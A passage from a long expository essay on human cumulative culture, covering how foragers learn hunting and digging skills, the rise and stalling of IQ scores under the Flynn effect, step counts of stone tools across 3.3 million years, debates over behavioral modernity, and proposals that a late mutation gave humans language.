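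Body size was the main limit on noticing smells, sounds and tracks, and on hitting a stationary target. Finding and catching the animals themselves took much more skill, which could take another 10 to 20 years to develop after a man was fully grown. This is the best evidence that hunting takes a long time to learn, but it comes from one society, and one of the researchers had helped develop the theory.

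Tests among the Hadza gave a very different result. Researchers paid people to dig tubers, shoot arrows at targets and climb baobab trees. Children who had spent years at boarding school dug and shot as well as those who had always lived in the bush. Men and women dug equally efficiently despite very different amounts of practice. Climbing ability did not change with age among those who attempted the climb.

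The archery result agrees with the Tsimane study, which also found that hitting a still target depends mostly on size. The Hadza tests did not include finding and stalking live animals, the skills that took Tsimane men longest to acquire. The digging result is more of a problem for Kaplan and colleagues, because tubers are among the foods supposed to require long experience.

Evidence from the Meriam of Torres Strait also goes against the theory. Children there reached adult efficiency sooner at fishing, which is hard to learn, than at collecting shellfish, which is easy, probably because their small bodies held them back on the reef. On Pemba, an island off Tanzania, people's foraging returns rose with age at different rates for different foods. But *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* found that people who knew more about the local environment did not bring home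 more.

Gurven and colleagues warn that comparisons like these can hide a real gap in skill between children and adults, because children may go out only on good days or adults may send them to the best places. But the theory clearly fits hunting better than it fits foraging in general.

### Other reasons for a long childhood

According to the grandmother hypothesis, long childhoods are a side effect of long lives. A woman too old to have more children can still pass on her genes by feeding her grandchildren, so selection favored women who lived longer. Once people were living longer, it became worthwhile to spend more years growing. This is the same trade-off Kaplan and colleagues describe, except that P rises because bodies get bigger. On this view, children are mainly waiting to grow up, and once they have, they should quickly learn to forage. That prediction fits the Hadza tests but not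 the Tsimane hunters.

The hypothesis also depends on how much food grandmothers produce. Hadza grandmothers dig up many tubers, while older Aché and Hiwi women produce little surplus. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) suggests that grandmothers may have been the main helpers earlier in human evolution, when children's brains were smaller and needed less energy.

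Hagen's simulations suggest that families needed several kinds of help. He varied how fast people learned to forage and how much adults produced, then calculated whether families could feed themselves. When mothers gave birth every three years until age 38, the average family fell short by 40 kilocalories a day. When they kept having children until 60, it fell short by 503. Older parents who had stopped having children could help younger families, which fits both theories. Most simulated populations also needed the food that people under 20 produced. The simulations show that populations could support slow learners, but they cannot show why childhood became so long, because Hagen assumed the learning speeds.

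Children may grow slowly because the brain needs so much energy. The brain uses about 65 percent of a baby's resting energy in the first year, according to *The emergence of humans* (Kaplan and Robson, 2002). Between 5 and 10, forager children gain 2.1 kilograms a year, less than young chimpanzees do, and keeping the body small leaves more energy for the brain. But this does not explain why selection favored a brain that needs so much energy. Learning to forage could be the reason, so the two explanations are compatible.

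### Practice and teaching

The Tsimane results suggest that grown men still have a lot to learn about hunting, but they don't show whom the men learn it from. They must learn some of it through their own practice. Aché men over 35 had hunted across nearly 12,000 square kilometers of forest during their lives, and nobody could have told them everything they had noticed there. One of the anthropologists who worked with Kaplan learned to chop down palms as fast as Aché women but never matched them at getting the starchy fiber out, even though he had experts to watch.

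Capuchin monkeys, like humans, take years to become good at finding food, though they have nothing like the accumulated know-how behind an Inuit bow. *Ontogeny of Foraging Competence in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus capucinus)* reports that adults were better than all younger monkeys, including those almost grown, at getting difficult fruits but not easy ones. Adult males and females did equally well on the difficult fruits, so strength probably does not fully explain the adults' advantage.

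Richerson and Boyd think long childhoods give people time to acquire culture, but they accept that the unusual features of human lives could be adaptations to the cognitive niche, the cultural niche or both. A hunter who worked everything out for himself and one who learned from a master could both peak at 33. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare equally experienced hunters who had better and worse teachers, and hunting records rarely include who taught whom.

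Culture can also make a skill quicker to learn. Tsimane men carried shotguns on 56 percent of the hunts in the study. Like Ada Blackjack's rifles, the guns probably replaced some of the hunter's own skill with other people's know-how. The age at which hunters peak is therefore a poor measure of how much they owe to earlier generations.

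## Rising IQ scores and the Flynn effect

Researchers can use IQ tests to look for the effects of culture, even though psychologists designed many of the tests to measure ability apart from learning. People have taken IQ tests for more than a century, or about four generations. Genes can't have changed much in that time, but schools, jobs and habits of thought have changed enormously.

### How Flynn found the rise

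An IQ score compares a person with other people. The publisher gives a new test to a large, representative sample of the population, then sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, at 15. About two thirds of the sample therefore score between 85 and 115. These results are the test's norms, and anyone who takes the test later gets a score relative to them.

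Publishers of IQ tests now usually collect new norms every 10 to 15 years, which resets the average to 100. TimesLIVE's *Smarter every year?* (2015) explains that they also had to add harder questions because people kept getting more of the old ones right. In the 1980s James Flynn, of the University of Otago in New Zealand, noticed that people who took both an old test and a new one usually scored higher on the old one, because its norms came from an earlier sample that had done worse. Psychologists call this rise in scores from one generation to the next the Flynn effect.

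*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost 4 million people tested in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Scores rose most on tests of fluid intelligence, which require almost no prior knowledge. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, people choose the shape that completes a pattern.

| Type of test | What it involves | Points gained per year | Gain over 50 years | Share of the older generation that an average person today would outscore |
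|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Reasoning about unfamiliar patterns | 0.41 | 20.5 | 91% |
| Spatial | Rotating objects in the mind | 0.30 | 15 | 84% |
| Full-scale | A mixture of tests | 0.28 | 14 | 82% |
| Crystallized | Vocabulary and general knowledge | 0.21 | 10.5 | 76% |

The last two columns assume that scores follow a bell curve and rose steadily for two generations of 25 years. On a full-scale test, a gain of 0.28 points a year comes to 14 points over 50 years, so someone who scores 100 today would score 114 on their grandparents' norms. An average grandparent would score 86 on today's norms, and about 14 percent of that generation would score below 70, a common cutoff for intellectual disability. On fluid tests, the figure would be 26 percent. A quarter of our grandparents' generation was plainly not intellectually disabled, so the tests cannot be measuring a fixed quantity of intelligence.

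The gains were uneven. Full-scale IQ scores rose by 0.8 points a decade early in the 20th century, 7.2 points a decade from the 1920s to 1935, then 2.1 until 1947, 3.0 until 1976 and 2.3 after that.

### Why genes cannot explain it

Animal breeders use a simple formula to predict how fast selection can change a trait:

R = h²S

R is the change per generation, S is how far the parents are above the population's average, and h² is heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genetic differences. If h² is 0.5, parents would have to average 114 to raise IQ by 14 points in two generations, or 7 per generation. That would happen if the lowest-scoring 58 percent of people had no children, and nothing like this took place in the 20th century.

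Genetic changes could also have raised scores if more people had children with partners from outside their small communities, which reduces the harm from inbreeding. But Pietschnig and Voracek report that this could account for a gain of only about 3 IQ points in 50 years, even under ideal conditions.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested genetic explanations more directly in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using data from Norway, which measured the abilities of nearly all young men for military service. According to the magazine *Reason*, the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers had blamed the fall on less able parents having more children.

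If average scores were falling because more children came from low-scoring families, younger brothers would not fall behind older ones. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so neither has a genetic advantage on average. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers born in different years. They adjusted for the slightly lower scores that later-born children usually get, and for changes in that gap over time. They also adjusted for missing scores, because more men had no score in later years, and those men tended to have low-scoring brothers. After these corrections, scores rose and fell within families just as much as they did in the country as a whole. More able men also had more children than less able men.

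This is very strong evidence that genes did not cause the rise and fall of IQ scores in Norway. The study does not identify which part of the environment mattered. It covers only men and a change of about 3 points, so it does not directly test the much larger gains earlier in the century, but those were faster, and so even harder to attribute to genes.

### Schooling, health and practice

Schooling is the best-supported cause of the rise in IQ scores. People who spend longer in school have higher IQs, but this could be because able students stay longer. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency. Some compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but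 differ by a year of schooling. Others used laws that made everyone stay in school longer, or compared people who had similar test scores earlier in life but different amounts of schooling.

The estimated gain was 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. The last figure is the least reliable because, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues, it comes from a weaker kind of study. An early test measures ability imperfectly, so students who go to university may already have been more able than their early scores suggested.

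Norway provides an especially good test of whether schooling raises IQ, because it extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. The order was close to random, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, and data on more than 100,000 men suggested a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling.

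If young people now get four more years of basic schooling than their grandparents did, that would add about 8 points at 2.06 points a year, more than half of the 14-point rise. But each additional year may not help as much as the last, and scores have also risen among children too young for school. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved fluid intelligence and working memory as well as knowledge. This seems to weaken Pietschnig and Voracek's argument that schooling cannot explain the large fluid gains because it should mainly increase knowledge.

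Better health probably helped too. Severe deprivation lowers IQ, as the Romanian orphanage studies showed. Gains were also much smaller during the Second World War than between the wars, perhaps because of hunger and stress. Countries with more infectious disease tend to have lower average scores, though they also tend to be poorer and have worse schools. Falling exposure to lead may have raised scores in recent decades, but it is unlikely to explain why scores rose fastest in the 1920s and 1930s, when motorists were beginning to use leaded gasoline.

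People may also have become better at taking tests. Someone who guesses on a multiple-choice test will score higher than an equally able person who leaves hard questions blank. Studies that measured guessing found that it explained part of the rise but left large gains unexplained. Scores were also rising before multiple-choice tests became common. Video games and computers are an even less convincing explanation, since children in rural Kenya gained about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, when few of them can have had much exposure to either.

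### Where scores have stopped rising

In the United States, the rise has slowed. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) looked at 186 people who took both the 2008 and 2024 versions of the most widely used adult IQ test. The difference between their two scores implied a gain of 1.2 points a decade, compared with the usual 3. A second sample, of 98 sixteen-year-olds, gave the same figure. Both samples are small, and the pandemic came between the two sets of norms.

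The exact rate can matter a great deal to individual defendants, because American courts cannot sentence people with intellectual disabilities to death. Guidelines recommend subtracting 0.3 points from a score for every year since the test's norms were collected. A defendant who scores 73 on a test with 16-year-old norms would drop to about 68 under that rule, but only to 71 at the newer rate.

Elsewhere the results conflict. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues found that German secondary school students' scores for reasoning about figures fell by about 5 points between 2012 and 2022. But Fuchs (2025) found in his thesis, *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, that German speakers' scores on Raven's matrices rose by about 4 points a decade between 2001 and 2024, with all of the gain after 2011. In Denmark, conscripts' scores rose by about 2 points between 1988 and the late 1990s, but nearly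 all of that gain was gone by 2004. *The Psychologist* reports that the researchers ruled out worse diets as the cause of the fall because average height had not changed. That is a reasonable argument, but better diets could still have helped scores rise earlier.

The newest data are on attention, which many people suspect smartphones have damaged. *No Age of Inattention* (2026) compared Austrian adults tested in 2025 with matched samples from 2000 to 2004. Selective attention had improved by 0.12 standard deviations, and the ability to ignore interference had barely changed. Sustained attention may have declined by 0.27 standard deviations, which would be about 4 points on the IQ scale over more than 20 years.

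Some apparent declines come from the tests themselves. Norway's conscripts have taken the same test since 1954, and words that were familiar then may puzzle a teenager now. In France, researchers reported a fall in scores, but others found a rise after accounting for questions that had become harder for reasons unrelated to ability. The latest meta-analysis, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, warns that such changes in the tests make the trends hard to interpret. It covers more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025. Depending on the ability tested, scores changed by between −0.11 and +0.30 points a year. There is no good evidence of a worldwide decline.

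### Thinking tools

Flynn first thought the gains had little to do with real intelligence, but later concluded that people had learned to see the world through "scientific spectacles." Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. An IQ test gives full marks for saying that both are mammals. The first answer may be more useful to a farmer, but modern schools and jobs reward people for classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases.

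Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, place the rise in IQ scores in a much longer history. People inherit thinking tools as well as physical ones. Fractions, decimals and algebra each took a long time to develop, but a child who learns them can solve problems that the cleverest people in earlier societies could not. Even counting, one of the simplest of these tools, makes a large difference. Some Nicaraguan homesigners, for example, use money but cannot count exactly.

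Henrich and Muthukrishna therefore regard IQ as a measure of skills that certain societies value and teach. Other societies develop different ones. Foragers in Bolivia and Malaysia are better than people in industrial societies at identifying smells, and children who go to school often become worse at finding their way through a forest. IQ scores rose quickly in rural American towns when roads, railroads and schools connected them to the rest of the country, and the same later happened in Guatemala and among the Tsimane. Those connections also brought money and medicine, so the timing is consistent with the cultural explanation but doesn't prove it.

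### Did general ability rise?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor, *g*, which many consider the best measure of intelligence. Greater fitness would improve people's running, jumping and swimming, while swimming lessons would mainly improve their swimming. IQ gains have been uneven across tests, so they look more like the result of learning particular skills than of a rise in *g*.

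Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise in Norway's scores came mostly from the test's figure matrices, that the later fall came from words and arithmetic, and that neither reflected a change in general ability (*g*). Pietschnig and Voracek also found smaller gains on tests more closely related to *g*, but they assumed that fluid tests are the least closely related, and many psychologists think Raven's matrices, a fluid test, measure *g* especially well.

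The connection between abilities may be changing. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* compared German-speaking samples from 2005 and 2024 and found that *g* had weakened, meaning that skill at one task predicted skill at another less well. Greater specialization could explain this. However, *Executive function Flynn effects* (2026) found that the connection had become slightly stronger among older Europeans.

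The objection is a good reason to doubt that people today are simply more intelligent than their grandparents. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the idea of thinking tools, because a tool should help most with the problems it suits. But it means Henrich and Muthukrishna can say culture makes people "smarter" only in their sense of being better at the problems their society gives them.

### What heritability means

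Differences in IQ within rich countries are substantially heritable, but this doesn't rule out a large effect of culture on average IQ. Heritability describes the sources of differences between people in a population and doesn't explain the population's average.

Suppose that genetic differences contribute 135 to the variance of IQ scores and environmental differences contribute 90. The total is 225, the square of the standard deviation of 15, and heritability is:

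135 / (135 + 90) = 0.6

If better schools then raise everyone's score by 14 points, people differ from each other as much as before. Heritability is still 0.6, although the environment caused the entire rise. If schools also become more alike, so that environmental variance falls to 45, heritability rises to 135/180 = 0.75. High heritability can therefore be partly a result of culture, because genes account for more of the remaining differences when a society gives everyone a similar education.

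It does imply that genes help explain who scores higher among people living in similar conditions, and that a large rise requires a large change in the environment. In the example, the standard deviation of environmental effects is √90, or about 9.5 points, so a 14-point rise would require the average environment to improve by about 1.5 standard deviations. William Dickens and Flynn suggested that small improvements multiply, because people who reason a little better also provide a more stimulating environment for everyone around them. Pietschnig and Voracek said in 2015 that nobody had yet found direct evidence of this.

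### A modern change and an ancient one

The Flynn effect shows that measured reasoning can change greatly within two generations while genes stay nearly the same. This makes it more plausible that human capability rose without the brain evolving. But it does not show that it did, and brains might still have evolved in important ways before or during the spread from Africa.

The causes of the modern rise in IQ scores also cannot explain the ancient rise in human capability. Mass schooling began only in the last few centuries, long after people had settled the Arctic and Australia. If we could give Raven's matrices to people who lived 50,000 years ago, a low score would not show they had worse brains than ours, because none of them had been to school.

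## When complex technology appears in the archaeological record

Archaeologists cannot test the reasoning of people who lived 50,000 years ago, but they can study the tools those people made. Stone tools are the only technology that survives from every stage of human evolution, so archaeologists use them to estimate when hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) began to inherit techniques too complex for one person to invent.

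Toolmakers shape a stone by striking flakes off it. Each flake leaves a scar, and because the scars overlap, an archaeologist can often work out the order of the blows. Waste flakes fill in missing stages, and archaeologists check their reconstructions by making similar tools. These reconstructions show the maker's method but not how the maker learned it, so archaeologists have to judge from the method's difficulty whether someone could have found it without help.

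### Counting the steps

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared the number of steps in toolmaking methods from across the archaeological record. According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back*, they used 62 methods from 57 sites. A step is a distinct technique, such as turning the stone between blows, heating it so that it flakes better, or pressing flakes off instead of striking them. Each technique counts once, however often the maker repeats it, so a tool that took a hundred blows might have only three steps.

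Paige and Perreault also needed to know how many steps are possible without cumulative culture. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), an earlier version of the study, explains some of the comparisons. Chimpanzees that crack nuts use a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle of the Republic of Congo make brush-tipped probes for catching termites, with five steps to make the brush and one to restore it. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly knocked flakes off stones, choosing at random among the places where a blow would work. They accidentally produced objects that looked like hand-axes and carefully prepared cores, with up to five steps. The 2024 study also used experiments with inexperienced human toolmakers, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

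| Tools | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| Comparison: apes, novices and random flaking | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Making a sharp flake in Ethiopia 2.6 million years ago took three steps. Making a hand-axe at Boxgrove in England about 500,000 years ago took nine. The longest method in Paige's earlier count had 19 steps and produced blades in Finland about 10,000 years ago. The toolmakers shaped the core on several sides, used hard and soft hammers, a punch and pressure, and then reworked some of the blades.

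Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. Other evidence from the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, supports this conclusion. Hearths became common, and people built wooden structures from logs they had cut with hafted tools. O'Madagain and Tomasello also date the earliest cumulative culture to this period, partly because attaching a stone point to a handle with adhesive is very hard to learn just by watching.

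### Making flakes without a teacher

Tools from before 1.8 million years ago took few steps to make, which suggests that early toolmakers could have worked out the methods on their own. *The Island Test for Cumulative Culture in the Paleolithic* (Tennie, Braun and colleagues, 2016) questioned the long-standing assumption that they must have taught or imitated each other. The island test is whether someone with no access to a technique could reinvent it.

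Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, tested whether 28 people could make stone tools without being shown how. Each spent up to four hours alone with a river cobble, a block of granite, a painted glass hemisphere and a box that would open if they cut a rope. Nobody mentioned stone tools. Afterwards, 25 reported that they had never seen anyone make one. All 25 had used at least one early flaking technique, and 22 had made a cutting tool and used it without further help. Two people had never heard of stone tools, and both made their first cutting tool in less than 25 minutes.

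This is convincing evidence that modern adults don't need a teacher to make simple flakes. It is weaker evidence about hominins with much smaller brains, because the participants had grown up with knives and probably knew that broken glass is sharp, and most had seen finished stone tools. The four captive chimpanzees in similar studies never learned to make sharp stone tools, even after people showed them how. In a 2015 experiment by Thomas Morgan and colleagues, people made better flakes when others could teach them with words or gestures.

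If toolmaking passed from one generation to the next, there should be no long periods without tools. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps among 91 African sites with simple Oldowan tools. They found four gaps of about 90,000 to 180,000 years and tested whether each was surprisingly long, given the spacing in time of the sites before or after it. None was, so they infer that toolmaking in Africa continued without a break from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago.

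But a gap of 180,000 years is more than 7,000 human generations, long enough for people to lose a simple skill and reinvent it. Key and colleagues think social learning is the most likely explanation for the continuity, but they admit that repeated reinvention would leave the same pattern. Even if each generation did learn from the last, the tools changed so little that the tradition would have accumulated few improvements.

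### How firm is the date?

The date of 600,000 years ago depends on how much more complex a tool has to be than the comparisons. Toolmakers at Nyabusosi used seven techniques about 1.8 million years ago, one more than the termite-fishing chimpanzees. Paige originally took this as a sign that hominins either already had cumulative culture or were under strong pressure to evolve it. The 2024 study dates the change later because tools became significantly more complex than the comparisons only after 600,000 years ago.

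The comparisons are also open to question. Some primatologists think chimpanzees have improved their termite tools over generations, and Paige accepts that the brush-tipped probe may involve some cumulative culture. If so, six steps is too high a limit for what animals can do without cumulative culture, and hominins passed the true limit earlier. Biting a twig to length and preparing the edge of a core each count as one step, but it is hard to say whether they are equivalent.

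Uneven preservation is a bigger problem. Erosion destroys old sites, so only 12 of Paige's original 56 methods came from before 770,000 years ago, and the other 44 came from the much shorter time since. A larger sample is more likely to include something exceptional, so tools could seem to become more complex even if nothing had changed. Suppose that in every period one site in 20 has an unusually long method. A sample of 12 sites would include at least one of these 46 percent of the time, and a sample of 44 would include one 90 percent of the time.

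Paige used simulations to see how much this matters. He estimated when new records for the number of steps began to be set more often. With all the data, there was a 90 percent probability that this happened between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. He then allowed for errors in dating and counting, and kept only about three of the recent methods so that recent sites were no more common than old ones. The range widened to the entire record, from 3.39 million years ago to the present, though the most likely dates were still in the last million years.

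The simulations considered only record-breaking tools, but the typical tool also became more complex. The median rose from five steps before 770,000 years ago to ten between then and 12,000 years ago, and finding more sites would not by itself double the median. The increase in complexity is therefore probably real, but its date could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of years.

Other measures of complexity also show that toolmaking became more demanding, but they do not always rank the tools in the same order. Querbes and colleagues describe toolmaking as a hierarchy of actions, and count four levels in Oldowan flaking and six in late hand-axe making. Muller, Shipton and Clarkson (2022), in *Stone toolmaking difficulty and the evolution of hominin technological skills*, filmed one expert using four methods. Long, narrow blades needed the most care. The expert took a median of 0.77 seconds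 to line up each blow for blades, compared with 0.60 for hand-axes, and 27 percent of the blades broke away from the core in the wrong place. The Levallois method, in which the maker shapes a core so that a later blow detaches a flake of a planned form, required less manual precision but involved the most intricate sequence of steps. Other hominins were making blades long before *Homo sapiens*, although archaeologists once treated blade-making as a mark of our species.

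Counting steps also misses improvements that make a tool simpler, and it cannot measure anything made of wood, hide or fiber. Wooden spears from 400,000 or more years ago survive at a few waterlogged sites in northern Europe, but few places in Africa could have preserved them. Mesoudi told Scientific American (*Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*) that ropes, nets and wooden structures might be older than the complex stone tools. The stone record is therefore better evidence that hominins had cumulative culture by a certain date than that they lacked it earlier.

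### What Neanderthals could make

If cumulative culture is 600,000 years old, it may have begun before the ancestors of Neanderthals separated from ours. Neanderthals would then have inherited the same abilities, and their tools should be about as complex as those of early *Homo sapiens*.

Paige found that the methods used by Neanderthals and their close relative *Homo heidelbergensis* had about as many steps as those *Homo sapiens* used before 12,000 years ago. The six methods from Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5. The eleven from *Homo sapiens* had 7 to 15, with a median of 10. With so few examples, Paige could have detected only a very large difference.

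Paige also counted the kinds of tools and cores at many more sites. The median was 6.5 kinds across 18 sites of Neanderthals and their relatives, and 8 across 104 sites of *Homo sapiens*. He describes this difference as not significant, but reports a p-value of 0.02, which most researchers would call significant. *Homo sapiens* may therefore have had a slightly more varied toolkit. That could reflect better brains, larger populations or a wider range of habitats.

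Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and their culture included more than tools. According to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, the archaeologists João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico argue that Neanderthals' pigments, perforated beads, burials and regional styles undermine the idea that symbols set *Homo sapiens* apart. Neanderthals could have picked up some of these practices through contact with our species, but they would still have needed the ability to learn them.

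Neanderthals made tools that probably required cumulative culture, yet they never spread across the planet as modern humans did. This is a difficulty for any explanation of the rise in human capability that relies on cumulative culture alone.

### Behavioral modernity

Behavioral modernity is a set of practices, such as making ornaments, art and composite tools, that archaeologists take as signs of minds like ours. *Expanding the causal menu* defines it more narrowly, as the cultural traits that are unique to *Homo sapiens* or much more developed in our species than in Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct group. Under this definition, new discoveries about Neanderthals can change which traits count as modern.

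For a long time most archaeologists thought painting, carving, sophisticated clothing and elaborate burials appeared suddenly in Europe between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when people with these practices arrived and soon replaced the Neanderthals. Later discoveries in Africa made this "human revolution" look much less sudden. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* lists pigments and shell ornaments from about 100,000 years ago, and engraved plaques from Blombos Cave in South Africa from about 80,000 years ago.

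*Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* outlines the main explanations that archaeologists now defend. Richard Klein still argues for a sudden change 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, but places it in Africa and attributes it to a genetic mutation. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argue that Africans developed modern practices gradually, starting 200,000 to 150,000 years ago. Nicholas Conard thinks the practices began separately in several parts of the world.

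Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African record region by region in *The revolution that still isn't*. They found that innovations started at different times in different places and lasted for different lengths of time, with long periods of little change between them. They found no point at which a complete package of modern behaviours appeared, and they reject both a sudden revolution and a steady rise. They think population size and contact between populations explain much of this pattern.

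Klein is right that something changed around 50,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether better preservation alone explained the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago and concluded that the increase was real. But an increase in ornaments doesn't show that people had only just become able to make them, and the earlier African finds are hard to explain if nobody had a modern mind until 50,000 years ago.

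The lack of such objects at older sites is weak evidence about the minds of the people who lived there. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Stibbard-Hawkes examined nearly complete records of the possessions of three African forager groups and found that many fully modern people would leave hardly any lasting evidence of their modernity. Foragers who move frequently own little, and much of what they own rots. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions from a single site without beads, but it is less persuasive when hundreds of sites over a very long period have none, unless people everywhere used perishable ornaments.

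### What the dates imply

If cumulative culture began 1.8 million years ago, it began around the time of *Homo erectus*, whose brain was considerably smaller than ours. Brains and accumulated knowledge would then have grown together for more than a million years. Accumulated knowledge could still explain the rise in human capability, but the claim that the brain stayed the same during that rise could apply only to its later part.

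A date of 600,000 years ago has a similar implication, because brains were still changing then. Key notes that features of brain shape like those of *Homo sapiens* appeared in the Middle Pleistocene, and he links the more complex hand-axes of that period to complex language. Colagè and d'Errico assessed how people would have had to teach each of the skills and practices they had dated, and concluded that effective explanation, perhaps with both gestures and speech, existed by at least 600,000 years ago. They think modern language took shape between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. As they acknowledge, these are present-day archaeologists' judgments about what is hard to learn. The judgments also come from much the same sparse record as the step counts.

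The claim that the brain did not change is more plausible if people assembled modern practices gradually after 200,000 years ago, because *Homo sapiens* already existed by then. Even so, complex technology appeared long after modern anatomy. *The mystery of language evolution* describes the traces left by the earliest members of our species as "remarkably archaic," and considers the late arrival of symbols significant. The lag could mean that people had modern brains long before they had accumulated enough knowledge to show it, or that the brain's wiring changed later in a way that skulls do not reveal.

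Similar lags occurred earlier in human evolution. *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human* points out that new kinds of hominids and new kinds of stone tools generally did not appear together, so it is risky to infer a change in the brain from a change in tools.

A sudden change 50,000 years ago would contradict the claim of an unchanged brain if a mutation caused it, but not if a population had crossed a threshold in how much knowledge it could retain. The patchy African record fits poorly with the mutation explanation, because when people in one region stopped making beads or finely worked points, they presumably kept the genes that had allowed their ancestors to make them. Genes could still have made such practices possible, but something else must have determined when people took them up and dropped them.

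### Why the steep rise came so late

If people were accumulating knowledge 600,000 years ago, it is odd that they took another 550,000 years to spread across the planet. For most of that time, they must have been losing knowledge almost as fast as they gained it, or reaching limits they could not get past. Slow but steady growth can't explain the delay, because even 0.1 percent growth per generation would have multiplied their knowledge more than three billion times over that period, which spans about 22,000 generations of 25 years each.

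In the retention model, a modest improvement in how much knowledge people retain can turn stagnation into exponential growth. A population could therefore stay just below the threshold for growth for hundreds of thousands of years and then cross it. The late rise need not have had a dramatic cause, and we cannot infer the cause from its speed. Larger or better-connected populations might have lost less knowledge. *The origins of human cumulative culture* emphasizes that connected populations could also combine inventions they had made separately. Better language would help people keep and combine ideas, and it could have come from cultural change, genetic change or both.

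Stone tools are a poor guide to the later part of the rise in human capability. In Paige's data, the median number of steps increased only from 10 to 11.5 after 12,000 years ago, although people in that period took up farming and built cities. Their most important new knowledge was about crops, animals, buildings and, eventually, metals and writing. Even if Klein is right about a mutation 50,000 years ago, it would not explain the timing of farming and cities, because farming began almost 40,000 years later.

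## Whether a late genetic change for language caused the surge

Richard Klein's proposed mutation would have reorganized the brain without visibly changing the skull, so archaeologists cannot look for it directly. Geneticists can look for it in living people's DNA, where a mutation that spread to everyone within the last 100,000 years should have left traces. Finding one that gave people language would contradict the claim that brains stayed much the same while human capability rose.

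### Two versions of the hypothesis

Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, reasoned from four premises:

1. People with modern or nearly modern skeletons lived in Africa by 100,000 years ago but behaved much like Neanderthals. They made few kinds of tools, used mostly local stone and did not fish.
2. Between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, behavior began to change quickly, while bodies stayed about the same.
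3. Earlier advances in behavior had roughly coincided with increases in brain size.
4. Brains had reached about their present size more than 150,000 years ago.

He concluded that the later advance also came from a change in the brain, but in its organization rather than its size. In Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter*, he suggested that a lucky mutation about 45,000 years ago might have produced the modern ability for spoken language.

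The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true, because larger populations or a cultural invention could also have sped up change without altering bodies. Klein himself pointed out evidence that is hard to reconcile with a late mutation. Barbed bone points from Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, seemed to be at least 90,000 years old. Neanderthals in France also seem to have made bone ornaments, presumably without the mutation, and Klein called this a major puzzle.

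The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky start from grammar instead of archaeology. They think the core of human language is Merge, an operation that combines two units into a new one. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), which Berwick and Chomsky co-wrote, explains how it works. Merge can combine "the" and "bow" into the set {the, bow}, then combine that set with "carve" to make {carve, {the, bow}}. Because Merge can apply to its own results, a limited vocabulary gives an unlimited number of sentences.

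Merge can also combine a phrase with a part of itself. For example, it can turn {boys, {eat, what}} into {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. An English speaker pronounces only the first "what", as in "Guess what boys eat", but understands it as the thing eaten.

Berwick and Chomsky's argument, which they set out most fully in their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, has five premises:

1. Merge accounts for the core of grammar.
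2. Only modern humans have it.
3. Nobody can have half of Merge, so it appeared in one step, probably through a single mutation that slightly rewired the brain.
4. The first symbolic objects are only about 100,000 years old, which leaves little time for several steps.
5. Merge first helped people think, and only later helped them communicate.

The fifth premise avoids the problem that the first person with the mutation would have had nobody to talk to in the new way, so an ability useful only in conversation would have given them no advantage. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, supporters of the theory usually date the change to between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely about 80,000.

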